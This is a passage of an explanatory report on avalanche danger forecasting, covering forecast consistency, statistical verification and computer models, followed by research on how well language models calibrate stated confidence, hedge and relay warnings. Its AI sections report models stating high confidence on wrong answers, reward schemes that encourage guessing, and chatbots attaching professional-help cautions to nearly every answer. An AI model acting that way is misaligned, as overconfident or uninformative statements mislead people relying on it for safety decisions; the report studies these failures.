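Real differences in the snow can't explain the whole gap. In Lombardy, three offices published forecasts for overlapping areas and agreed only 63% of the time. Another Lombard region lies between three Swiss regions. Its danger level matched theirs on only 47 to 59% of days, while the Swiss regions matched each other on 79 to 90%, even though the Lombard region separates some of them. Lombardy's forecasters used levels 4 and 5 there on 5.2% of days, while Swiss forecasters used them in the neighboring regions on less than 1.2%.

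Some of this comes from the size of the regions. A forecaster for a large region must choose between publishing the highest level anywhere in it and the level that applies to most of it, and the danger scale did not specify which. Techel and colleagues calculated that if the Aosta Valley had published only the highest level for its whole territory, the share of days at 4-High or above would have risen from 2.3% to 6.8%, with no change in the snow or the forecasters.

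These winters came before the current EAWS Matrix, which the services adopted in 2022 partly to reduce such differences. In its first three winters, forecasters applied the matrix fairly consistently to dry snow, but they classified stability very differently when wet or gliding snow was the problem. Consistent use of the matrix also doesn't prove that forecasters agree about the snow, since they may just be following the matrix, and two services that do agree can both be wrong.

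### Avalanches around Davos

Avalanche records come closer to testing whether the levels are right. In *On the relation between avalanche occurrence and avalanche danger level*, Schweizer, Mitterer and colleagues (2020) compared the danger level on 3,533 days with 13,918 avalanches that observers had mapped over 21 winters in an area of about 300 square kilometres around Davos.

| Danger level | Days | Days with a recorded avalanche | Average number on those days |
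|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Low | 303 | 9% | 2 |
| 2-Moderate | 1,766 | 25% | 3 |
| 3-Considerable | 1,366 | 54% | 8 |
| 4-High | 94 | 99% | 64 |
| 5-Very High | 4 | 100% | 41 |

The number of avalanches rises steeply with the danger level, particularly from level 3 to level 4. The records are probably incomplete for two of the four days at level 5. Schweizer and colleagues suggest that "many" avalanches at 4-High should mean at least 10 per 100 square kilometres. That would give forecasters a minimum number for a word they have had a lot of trouble with.

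But before the analysis, the researchers corrected 129 of the levels that forecasters had published, mostly because the recorded avalanches didn't fit. They lowered 22 days from level 4 or 5 to level 3, and raised 69 days from level 2 or 3 to level 4. Part of the jump at 4-High is therefore circular, since a day could end up at that level because it had very many avalanches.

On 69 of the 94 days that warranted 4-High in hindsight, forecasters had announced a lower level. This probably overstates their errors, because the researchers relied heavily on natural avalanches and may have lowered the level on some days when few avalanches released naturally but people could have triggered them almost anywhere. Still, a forecast can be right on most days and miss many of the most active ones, because those days are so rare.

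The Davos records also cast doubt on how forecasters distinguish levels 2 and 3. In the forecasters' own records, these levels typically differ only in avalanche size, but around Davos the mix of sizes was practically the same at levels 1 to 3, while the number of avalanches rose with the level. The two findings are partly compatible, because forecasters estimate the largest plausible avalanche, and the largest avalanche of the day did tend to be bigger at higher levels.

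At 4-High, days with natural wet-snow avalanches averaged 56 of them, compared with 22 on days with natural dry-snow avalanches. Either forecasters are slower to raise the level for wet snow, or observers find wet avalanches easier to record.

### Can forecasters divide a level into finer steps?

Danger can vary widely within each of the five levels. Since the winter of 2016/17, Swiss forecasters have added a minus, a neutral sign or a plus to every level except 1-Low when the snow is dry, so 3+ means the danger is near the top of level 3. SLF has published these sub-levels since December 2022. Forecasters choose the level first and then decide where the day's danger falls within it. People generally struggle to use more than about seven categories reliably, but find it easier to compare a case with others in the same category.

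Nobody had defined the sub-levels, so Techel, Mayer and their colleagues tested whether the sub-levels were at least in the right order. As indicators, they used data on avalanches, danger signs, snow tests, accidents on ski tours and two computer models that the forecasters had not seen. Of 74 steps from one sub-level to the next, the indicator rose clearly in 69 and fell clearly in two.

Some of the differences are large enough to matter to a skier. For the same distance travelled in avalanche terrain, accidents were 2.8 times as frequent at 3+ as at 3−. They only roughly doubled from 2+ to 3−, where the published level changes. A reader who sees only the five levels would miss the larger increase.

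This is good evidence that Swiss forecasters can make finer distinctions on average, but it doesn't show that the plus or minus is right on a particular day. However, when the forecast level differed from the level two observers agreed on, the sub-level was the one closest to their rating in 70% of cases. For example, the forecast was 2+ when both observers said 3, which is less wrong than a plain 2. The result comes from a single team of eight forecasters, and the objection that other countries would draw the lines in other places still stands.

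### How a computer arrives at a danger level

Computers can now produce danger levels too. Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model*, describe a Swiss system for dry snow that works in four steps:

1. More than 100 automatic weather stations, mostly above the treeline, send measurements every hour. For a forecast, a weather model adds the next 24 hours.
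2. A physical model called SNOWPACK uses these data to simulate the layers of snow at each station, on flat ground and on imaginary 38-degree slopes facing north, east, south and west.
3. Software condenses the weather and the simulated layers into about 30 numbers, such as the new snow of the past three days or how deep a skier would sink in.
4. A random forest, which is a collection of 1,000 decision trees, turns these numbers into a probability for each level from 1 to 4. Each tree works through a series of thresholds, such as whether more than a certain amount of snow has fallen, and the system averages their answers.

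The system predicts the most probable level. It can also give a value between levels by averaging them, weighted by their probabilities. If it assigns 40% to level 3 and 60% to level 4, the result is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. These percentages are the probability that a forecaster would choose each level, not the probability of an avalanche, because the trees were trained on 20 years of forecasters' ratings.

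A station's danger level may not hold for the whole region, however. The Swiss Data Science Center's *RAvaFcast* describes how a second model estimates danger levels between the stations, and a third step then calculates one level for each warning region. Three forecasters on duty in Davos each prepare their own assessment before they agree on the bulletin. According to Sciena's *AI – Avalanche Intelligence at the SLF*, the forecasters first included a model's output in these discussions in the winter of 2023/24.

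### Seventy per cent agreement

The system ran live for the first time in the winter of 2020/21. Only one forecaster saw its predictions and did not use them for the bulletin, so they did not influence the published danger levels. Within the core zone, the system gave the same level as the bulletin in about 70% of cases. A program that always predicted 3-Considerable would have matched the bulletin in about 39%. When the system's level differed from the bulletin's, it was almost always by one level, and the system's was usually lower.

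The computer model did worst where persistent weak layers were common. At one station above Davos, its value fell from 3 to 1.5 during February, while forecasters lowered the level much more slowly. The model relies mostly on recent snowfall and much less on the simulated stability of old layers. This weakness matters for skiers because a persistent weak layer is the problem they are least likely to notice themselves.

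The forecasters may also have been too cautious that February. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with human judgement can't show whether the forecasters were wrong. A model trained on forecasters' ratings may copy their mistakes, so agreeing with them doesn't make it accurate. If the bulletin is wrong one day in five, a perfect model would agree with it only 80% of the time, while one that reproduced every human error would agree 100% of the time.

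### Humans and models against real avalanches

Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* by testing both the bulletin and three computer models against actual avalanches. They looked up what each had predicted for the place and day of 2,977 natural and 1,223 human-triggered dry slab avalanches from the three winters to 2024/25. Because nobody records where avalanches don't happen, they also looked up the predictions for 709 other points in the mountains on every day, to see how common each prediction was.

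They then divided the number of avalanches at each sub-level by the number of these background points. If a sub-level accounts for 2% of the background but 20% of the avalanches, avalanches are ten times as frequent at that sub-level as on average. To compare the models fairly with the forecasters, they sorted each model's predictions into groups of the same size as the forecasters' sub-levels.

For natural avalanches, this ratio typically rose by a factor of 2.2 per step in the human forecasts and by 1.6 to 2.1 in the models. For human-triggered avalanches, the factors were 1.5 to 1.7 in the human forecasts and just under 1.5 in the models. The human forecasters' advantage was small but statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the model built specifically for natural avalanches.

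The forecasters had an advantage over the models because they had seen the models' output and knew about recent avalanches and field observations that the models did not receive. But skiers read the bulletin and avoid the slopes it warns about, which reduces the number of human-triggered avalanches at the highest levels and makes the bulletin look less accurate than it is. Techel and colleagues conclude that it may be becoming appropriate to switch to mainly machine-made forecasts, at least in a country with as many weather stations as Switzerland. The results support using the models wherever observations are scarce. They don't yet support doing without forecasters, since the three models cover only dry snow and nobody has measured how well forecasters would do without the models.

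### Avalanches seen from space

Human observers miss many avalanches, especially during storms. Radar satellites can detect the rough debris that avalanches leave behind, even through clouds and in darkness. In *Data-driven prediction of satellite-observed avalanche activity from snowpack simulations* (2026), Grahn, Bianchi and colleagues mapped this debris across Norway and parts of Sweden over five winters. They measured avalanche activity with an index that gives more weight to larger debris, then trained a neural network to predict the next day's activity from five days of simulated snowpack, without using forecasters' opinions.

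The network was trained on four winters and evaluated on the fifth. Averaged over the whole area and six days, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the satellite record. In individual squares of 20 by 20 kilometres, the correlation was only 0.55, which means the predictions accounted for about 30% of the variation. During the most active period, in late March 2020, the network predicted only 60% of the observed activity.

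So the network could track the rise and fall of avalanche activity over a winter across a large area, but it was much less reliable for a single valley and underestimated activity on the worst days. Even these figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers also used the fifth winter to choose the best version of the network. The satellites usually passed only every six days, so the exact date of an avalanche is unknown, and they can miss small or dry avalanches. But neither forecasters nor skiers have much influence on the satellite record, so testing the published danger levels against it would be valuable.

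### How to check a stated probability

All of these studies test whether avalanches become more frequent as the forecast danger rises. They can't show whether events given "a 30% chance" happen about 30% of the time. To check that, a forecaster has to publish numerical probabilities, and someone has to compare them with what happened. The method is the same whether the forecaster is a person, a computer model or a chatbot.

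Suppose natural avalanches occur in a valley on 20 of 100 winter days, and three forecasters state the chance each morning. Anna says 20% every day. Ben divides the days into quiet, doubtful and dangerous ones. Clara divides them exactly as Ben does, but states more extreme numbers. A reliability table groups the days by the stated probability and shows how often avalanches followed:

| Type of day | Days | Days with avalanches | Observed share | Ben said | Clara said |
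|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Doubtful | 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Dangerous | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, and Clara is overconfident. Anna is perfectly calibrated too, because her table would have a single row with 20% stated and 20% observed, but her forecast doesn't help anyone choose a day. A road manager who closes the road whenever the chance exceeds 10% would keep it closed all winter if he used Anna's forecasts. If he used Ben's, he would close it on 40 days and keep it open on 60, three of which would have avalanches.

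The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines calibration and usefulness in one number. For each day, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if an avalanche occurred and 0 if not. The score is the average of the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. On a day with an avalanche, Anna scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and on a day without one, (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Her average is (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04) ÷ 100 = 0.16. The score can be split into three parts:

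Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share. Resolution measures how far the observed shares in the groups differ from the overall rate of 20%, and is high if the forecaster separates dangerous days from quiet ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often avalanches happen, so no forecaster can change it. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

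| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.16 | 0.1075 |
| Clara | 0.0175 | 0.0525 | 0.16 | 0.125 |

Clara beats Anna even though only Anna's numbers are right. Clara's mistake is also easier to correct. After enough days, someone can replace her "100%" with 80%, her "50%" with 30% and her "0%" with 5%, which turns her forecasts into Ben's. Anna's forecasts can't be improved this way because they contain no information about which days are dangerous. In these terms, the Swiss studies show that danger levels have resolution, although nobody can check their calibration.

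A hundred days are too few to judge even Ben with confidence. If the true chance of an avalanche on each of his ten dangerous days had been only 60%, there would still have been about a one-in-six chance of avalanches on eight or more of them.

### The problem with rare accidents

A skier would rather know the chance of an accident on her own tour than the regional danger level, but that chance is far harder to check. If a website told users that one in 20,000 tours like theirs ends in an avalanche accident, and the true risk were twice as high, it would take records of many thousands of tours to detect the error.

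If the website is right, we would expect one accident in 20,000 tours. But there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none, and a 14% chance even if the true risk were double. Seeing no accidents in 20,000 tours is therefore only weak evidence that the website is right.

To test the website's figure properly, we should decide in advance how many accidents would count as evidence against it. With 180,000 tours, we would expect nine accidents at the stated risk and 18 at twice that risk. Suppose we reject the figure if there are 15 or more. If accidents happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A correct figure would then fail the test about 4% of the time, within the usual limit of 5%. A figure that is only half the true risk would fail about 79% of the time, so 180,000 tours are usually enough to detect an error of a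 factor of two. To detect a risk 50% higher than stated about as reliably, we would need about 30 expected accidents, or 600,000 tours.

Someone who tours 20 days a winter would need 9,000 winters to collect 180,000 tours. A whole country could collect that many quickly, since people in Switzerland spent more than two million days on winter backcountry tours in 2013. But the website's operators would have to know which tours its figure applied to, whether people followed the planned route, and whether each of them came home safely. If the website sorts tours into several risk classes, each class needs enough tours to expect nine accidents, which is 1.8 million tours for a stated risk of 1 in 200,000.

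The Brier score is little help in checking risks this small. If the true risk is 1 in 20,000, a website that always states a risk of zero and one that always states double the true risk get the same average score, 0.00005. Stating the correct risk improves the average score by only 0.0000000025, a difference that random variation would hide in any realistic number of tours.

Relative risk is easier to check, and the Swiss GPS studies needed only a sample of safe tours to estimate it. Researchers can also check earlier links in the chain, such as whether natural avalanches or danger signs occur as often as a model predicts, because these are much more common than accidents. If a model fails such a check, its estimate of accident risk is probably wrong too. Even if it passes, it could still be wrong about how often skiers trigger avalanches or get caught in them.

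## Do language models express confidence that matches the facts?

A ski website would need records of about 180,000 tours to check a single figure for accident risk. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are easier to check. Researchers can ask them thousands of questions with known answers, then compare the confidence expressed in the replies with the share that are right.

A percentage in a chatbot's reply can express its confidence in an answer that anyone can look up, as in "I'm 90% sure that today's level is 3-Considerable." It can also express the probability of an event, as in "There is a 30% chance of a natural avalanche in this valley tomorrow." Researchers have mostly studied the first kind, although a hazard forecast is more like the second.

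### Four ways to get a probability from a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For a short answer, they can feed the answer back to the model, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers. Token probabilities are also a poor measure of confidence after long written reasoning, because once the reasoning reaches an answer, the model gives that answer a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

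Users can ask a model for a number, such as "80%", or go by phrases such as "probably". The model generates both as text, so they may not match its internal probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that such phrases are often miscalibrated and don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count the answers. If eight replies out of ten agree, that suggests 80% confidence. But agreement only shows how often the model gives an answer, and it may give that answer out of habit. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10.

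### How training distorts confidence

Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If the judges prefer answers that sound sure, the model will sound sure more often, whether or not it is right. Such training can also favour wording too vague to be called wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Tian and colleagues (2023) of models trained on human feedback. The confidence these models stated in words was better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

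When training a model on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, developers often give it a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores as high as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model is rewarded for guessing when it is unsure.

Damani and colleagues measured the effect on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that it often lacked the facts it needed. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers. This average, called the expected calibration error, doesn't square the gap as the calibration error in the Brier score does.

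After training that graded its answers as right or wrong, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence every time would have the same error, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

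reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence costs 1.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Claiming 100% confidence would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average. Stating 30% would score 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × (−0.09) = 0.09. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which scores p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

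| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost removed the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions it more than halved the error, but the remaining average gap of 21 points is still large. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.34.

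Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later found a weakness in this kind of training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, they tested three small models and found that the models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Training can reward a model only for confidence values it tries, so the models seldom learned to use low ones.

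When the team applied the calibration reward to mathematics, calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It resembled the forecaster Anna, who said 20% every day. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 69%. Wang, Luo and their colleagues improved both measures by first showing the model examples with confidence values across the whole scale. Both studies used small models, so they don't show how well the method would work on the largest ones.

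### Confidence and accuracy in recent models

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models a 34-question quiz on reading charts and tables, with three variants of each question.

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 96.1% | 89.9% |
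| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Five of the models were right about as often as their stated confidence implied, or more often. Gemini's stated confidence was the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Gemini made about five times as many mistakes, so a user could not have told from that number which model to rely on.

Sánchez also had models search a folder of financial documents. When the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, accuracy was only 68 to 81%, and he reports that the models' stated confidence was the same whether their answers were right or wrong. The test had just 41 questions, and its results depended partly on how strictly he graded the answers.

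Small models are relevant to skiers because they can run on a phone without reception. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one that manufacturers already ship on devices. On factual questions, its average confidence was 98.8% and its calibration error was 0.70, which implies about 29% of its answers were right. Its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Larger models can judge their chances of success better, even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open mathematical conjectures and then try 87 of them. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

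### Forecasts of real events

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Participants give probabilities for future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are about how published statistics will change.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier article, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By the summer of 2026, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts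 of several models, so people shouldn't expect the same accuracy when they ask an ordinary chatbot a quick question.

The superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits more from access to data than from judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its objection matters less for avalanches, because a good forecast is just as useful to a skier if it comes from better data.

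A model can have a good Brier score and still give probabilities that don't match how often events happen, so Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) measured calibration separately in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They asked eight recent models 287 yes-or-no questions as they stood on 1 July 2026, and let them search only for material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although the two were almost equally accurate overall.

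With 287 questions in ten groups, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would show an error of around 0.05 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra's result is about as good as this test can detect. It is the most encouraging evidence so far that a language model can state probabilities people can use directly, for instance to decide whether salting a road is worth the cost.

On the 13 weather questions, however, the models did no better on average than always answering 50%. This is weak evidence against using them for avalanches, because there were so few questions and their thresholds came from the same month of the previous year or the official normal. That made the questions more like a seasonal outlook than a bulletin for the next day.

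A skier who asks several chatbots about avalanche risk may learn little more than from asking one, because their answers aren't necessarily independent. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none beat the betting market's Brier score, a measure of how accurate probability forecasts are.

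### What readers conclude from the wording

A model's good calibration helps a reader only if its wording conveys how confident it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its token probabilities, and most knew too little about the subject to judge the answer themselves.

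The models' token probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A detailed paragraph about wind and snow could therefore make a bad judgement about a slope more convincing. Citations may have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

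The choice of words helped more. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they had no better way to answer when they doubted the model. A skier who doubts a chatbot can at least choose a gentler slope. The models in this study are several generations old, but the effect of length depends on readers, who have changed much less.

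However, hedges have to appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of adding them to an AI system's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers hedged only the wrong contributions, people's acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the researchers used the system's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 13 of the 42 were on correct contributions, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged wrong contributions fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

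### Cautions on nearly every answer

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health care. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to patients and caregivers.

Suppose one case in ten is urgent and every urgent case gets this advice. A patient who receives it has a 10.5% chance (10 ÷ 95) that her case is urgent, compared with 10% before she asked. The advice may still be sound, as advice to carry an avalanche transceiver always is, but it can't work as a warning. The American terrorism scale, which never fell below yellow nationally, had the same fault. The models gave the advice less often to clinicians (66%), which makes sense, but that difference depends on who is asking and gives little information about how serious the case is.

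Readers learn something from a disclaimer only if models reserve it for the cases that need it, so dropping disclaimers doesn't solve the problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Readers learn almost nothing from the absence of a disclaimer that rare. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that standard notices can even backfire, because people may stop noticing them or may take a remark that an answer could be inaccurate as a sign of honesty.

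A model can also be uninformative by always choosing words from the middle of the scale. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a catastrophic flood. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether models used stronger phrases for higher values, with a penalty for phrases they never used.

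GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty. All nine models mostly rated the estimates "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", even when the researchers gave them the exact figures. The test may be too harsh, because even the least certain sets had a standard deviation of at most about seven percentage points, which gave little reason to choose "completely uncertain".

To tell whether a hedge is informative, researchers must compare how often it appears in right and wrong answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found hedges in the answers to 39% of the failed questions they examined for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not count hedges in right answers, so Anthropic's models may be better at flagging mistakes or may hedge more overall.

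### The same question in other words

Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency. They wrote 136 groups of four questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Within a group, the questions differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The right answer can differ too, so the questions are not always exact rewordings of each other. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated how often it would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row.

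| Model | Right on a single try | All four questions right, four times each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The second measure is strict, because one mistake in 16 tries fails the whole group. Refusals also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups (0.978 to the power of 16), but it did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time.

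Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would therefore have produced a right answer in very few of these cases. Rewording the question is a better check, because among the 12 best models, when a group of four questions produced any mistakes, usually only one of the questions produced them. If a skier describes her plan twice in different words and gets two different answers, at least one is wrong and she shouldn't rely on either.

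The mistakes would be rarer in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image. So a chatbot may be least reliable when a skier uploads a map or the bulletin's compass diagram, which some people also misread.

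A test for graded warnings would keep the facts of a tour the same and change only how the skier describes them, for example by reordering the sentences or giving the elevation in feet. The risk statement should not change. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tried something similar by putting the same probabilities into six different stories, from floods to restaurant tips. The story affected how well most of the models chose their words, but it made almost no difference for GPT-5.4.

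## Should a language model relay the official forecast or judge the user's own plan?

When a skier asks a chatbot "Can we ski the north side tomorrow?", the model can relay the official bulletin, perhaps translated or in plainer words, and leave the decision to her. Or it can compare the bulletin with her route and tell her whether the plan looks sensible. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of language models giving avalanche advice, so the evidence comes from translation tools, medicine and a few mountain rescues.

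### The case for relaying the bulletin

If forecasters realise at 7 am that they underestimated a storm, they can correct the bulletin for all readers at once. They don't know what a chatbot told people in thousands of private chats, and they can't correct it. After an accident, anyone can look up what the warning service published that day.

A model that sticks to the bulletin also has less room to invent details. Small changes in wording matter because many of the terms have agreed meanings. PlanetSKI's *New Avalanche Bulletin App is Out* (2026) gives the example of level 3, which is "considerable" in English, not "marked", the literal translation from French. A reader who sees "marked" won't find it on the danger scale.

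Relaying the official forecast doesn't require a language model. Swiss forecasters compose their bulletin from a catalogue of phrases that software can translate automatically. According to *Evaluating the fully automatic multi-language translation of the Swiss avalanche bulletin* (2014), the translations needed no proofreading after two years of use. In a blind test, people who tried to tell them from the old manual translations were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The method works because avalanche bulletins need only a small range of sentences, but it would be hard to extend to languages with very different grammar.

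### AI translation of bulletins and storm warnings

AvalancheClarity, a free app by the British guidebook author Simon Perry, uses AI to translate French avalanche bulletins. It came out in late March 2026, and people installed it 1,000 times by the end of the month. By early April it offered full AI translations for 12 of France's 36 mountain areas and bulletins in eight languages for all 134 Swiss areas. The app draws on a database of official terms and explains each one when the reader taps it.

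SnowBrains' *AvalancheClarity* describes AI-written summaries of what the risks "actually mean for your day on the mountain". This goes a little beyond relaying the forecast, although the app doesn't know where the reader plans to go. Choosing what to put in a summary already takes judgement. A summary that leaves out the core zone, the aspects and elevations where the danger is greatest, can leave a skier on the wrong slope even if every sentence in it is correct.

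Skiers and trainers have praised the app, but nobody appears to have published a test of its accuracy. According to the App Store's *AvalancheClarity* page, translations and explanations may contain inaccuracies, and users should always consult the official bulletin. This advice is of little help to people who installed the app because they can't read French.

The official version can also be a machine translation. Avalanche Canada uses the AI translator DeepL for its French bulletins, and professional translators don't review them, according to its *Automatic Translations*. It chose DeepL after internal testing and regularly monitors the results, but gives no error rate.

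The US National Weather Service has published more about how it checks its translations. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot project with the translation company LILT. Bilingual forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, corrected the software's Spanish drafts of hurricane products, and the software learned from each correction. Translating a public advisory took the forecasters 45 minutes to an hour before the project and five to seven minutes by 2023. By then, the software's accuracy score had risen from an estimated 65% to 99%.

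That score measures how closely the software's wording matches the editors' wording, not whether the public understands it. The San Juan forecasters had long translated "thunderstorm" as "tronada", a word that Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise. Software that learned to write "tronada" would have matched the editors perfectly. The team found the problem by asking bilingual staff from different backgrounds, and switched to "tormenta eléctrica".

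A second AI system now translates each text back into English, and software flags where the meaning differs from the original, as Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*. This check can catch a wrong time or a missing "not", but it would probably have missed "tronada", which translates back correctly.

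A model that only relays official forecasts still needs people to maintain it. Yoksoulian (2026), in *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*, reports that more than 30 of the weather service's 122 local offices use the translation system. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026) found that the service had not set measurable goals for the project or documented what resources it needed. Smart Cities Dive reports that the annual contract fell from about $1 million to $600,000 in 2025, which left the service with "limited ability" to improve the translations.

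### The case for judging the plan

A skier who asks about a particular slope may already know the danger level. But many of the groups that the German Alpine Club interviewed didn't know which slopes the bulletin warned about, and even trained people made mistakes in the North American map exercise. If a model only relays the bulletin, users still have to work out whether the warning applies to their slope, which is the step they find hardest.

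A language model can help users apply the bulletin to their own plan. It can ask which way the slope faces, compare the answer with the bulletin's core zone, and point out when a gentle path runs beneath a steep face. The forecaster who wrote the bulletin had no chance to ask each user about their route. This help would be most useful to people with little training, who may not know which details of their plan matter.

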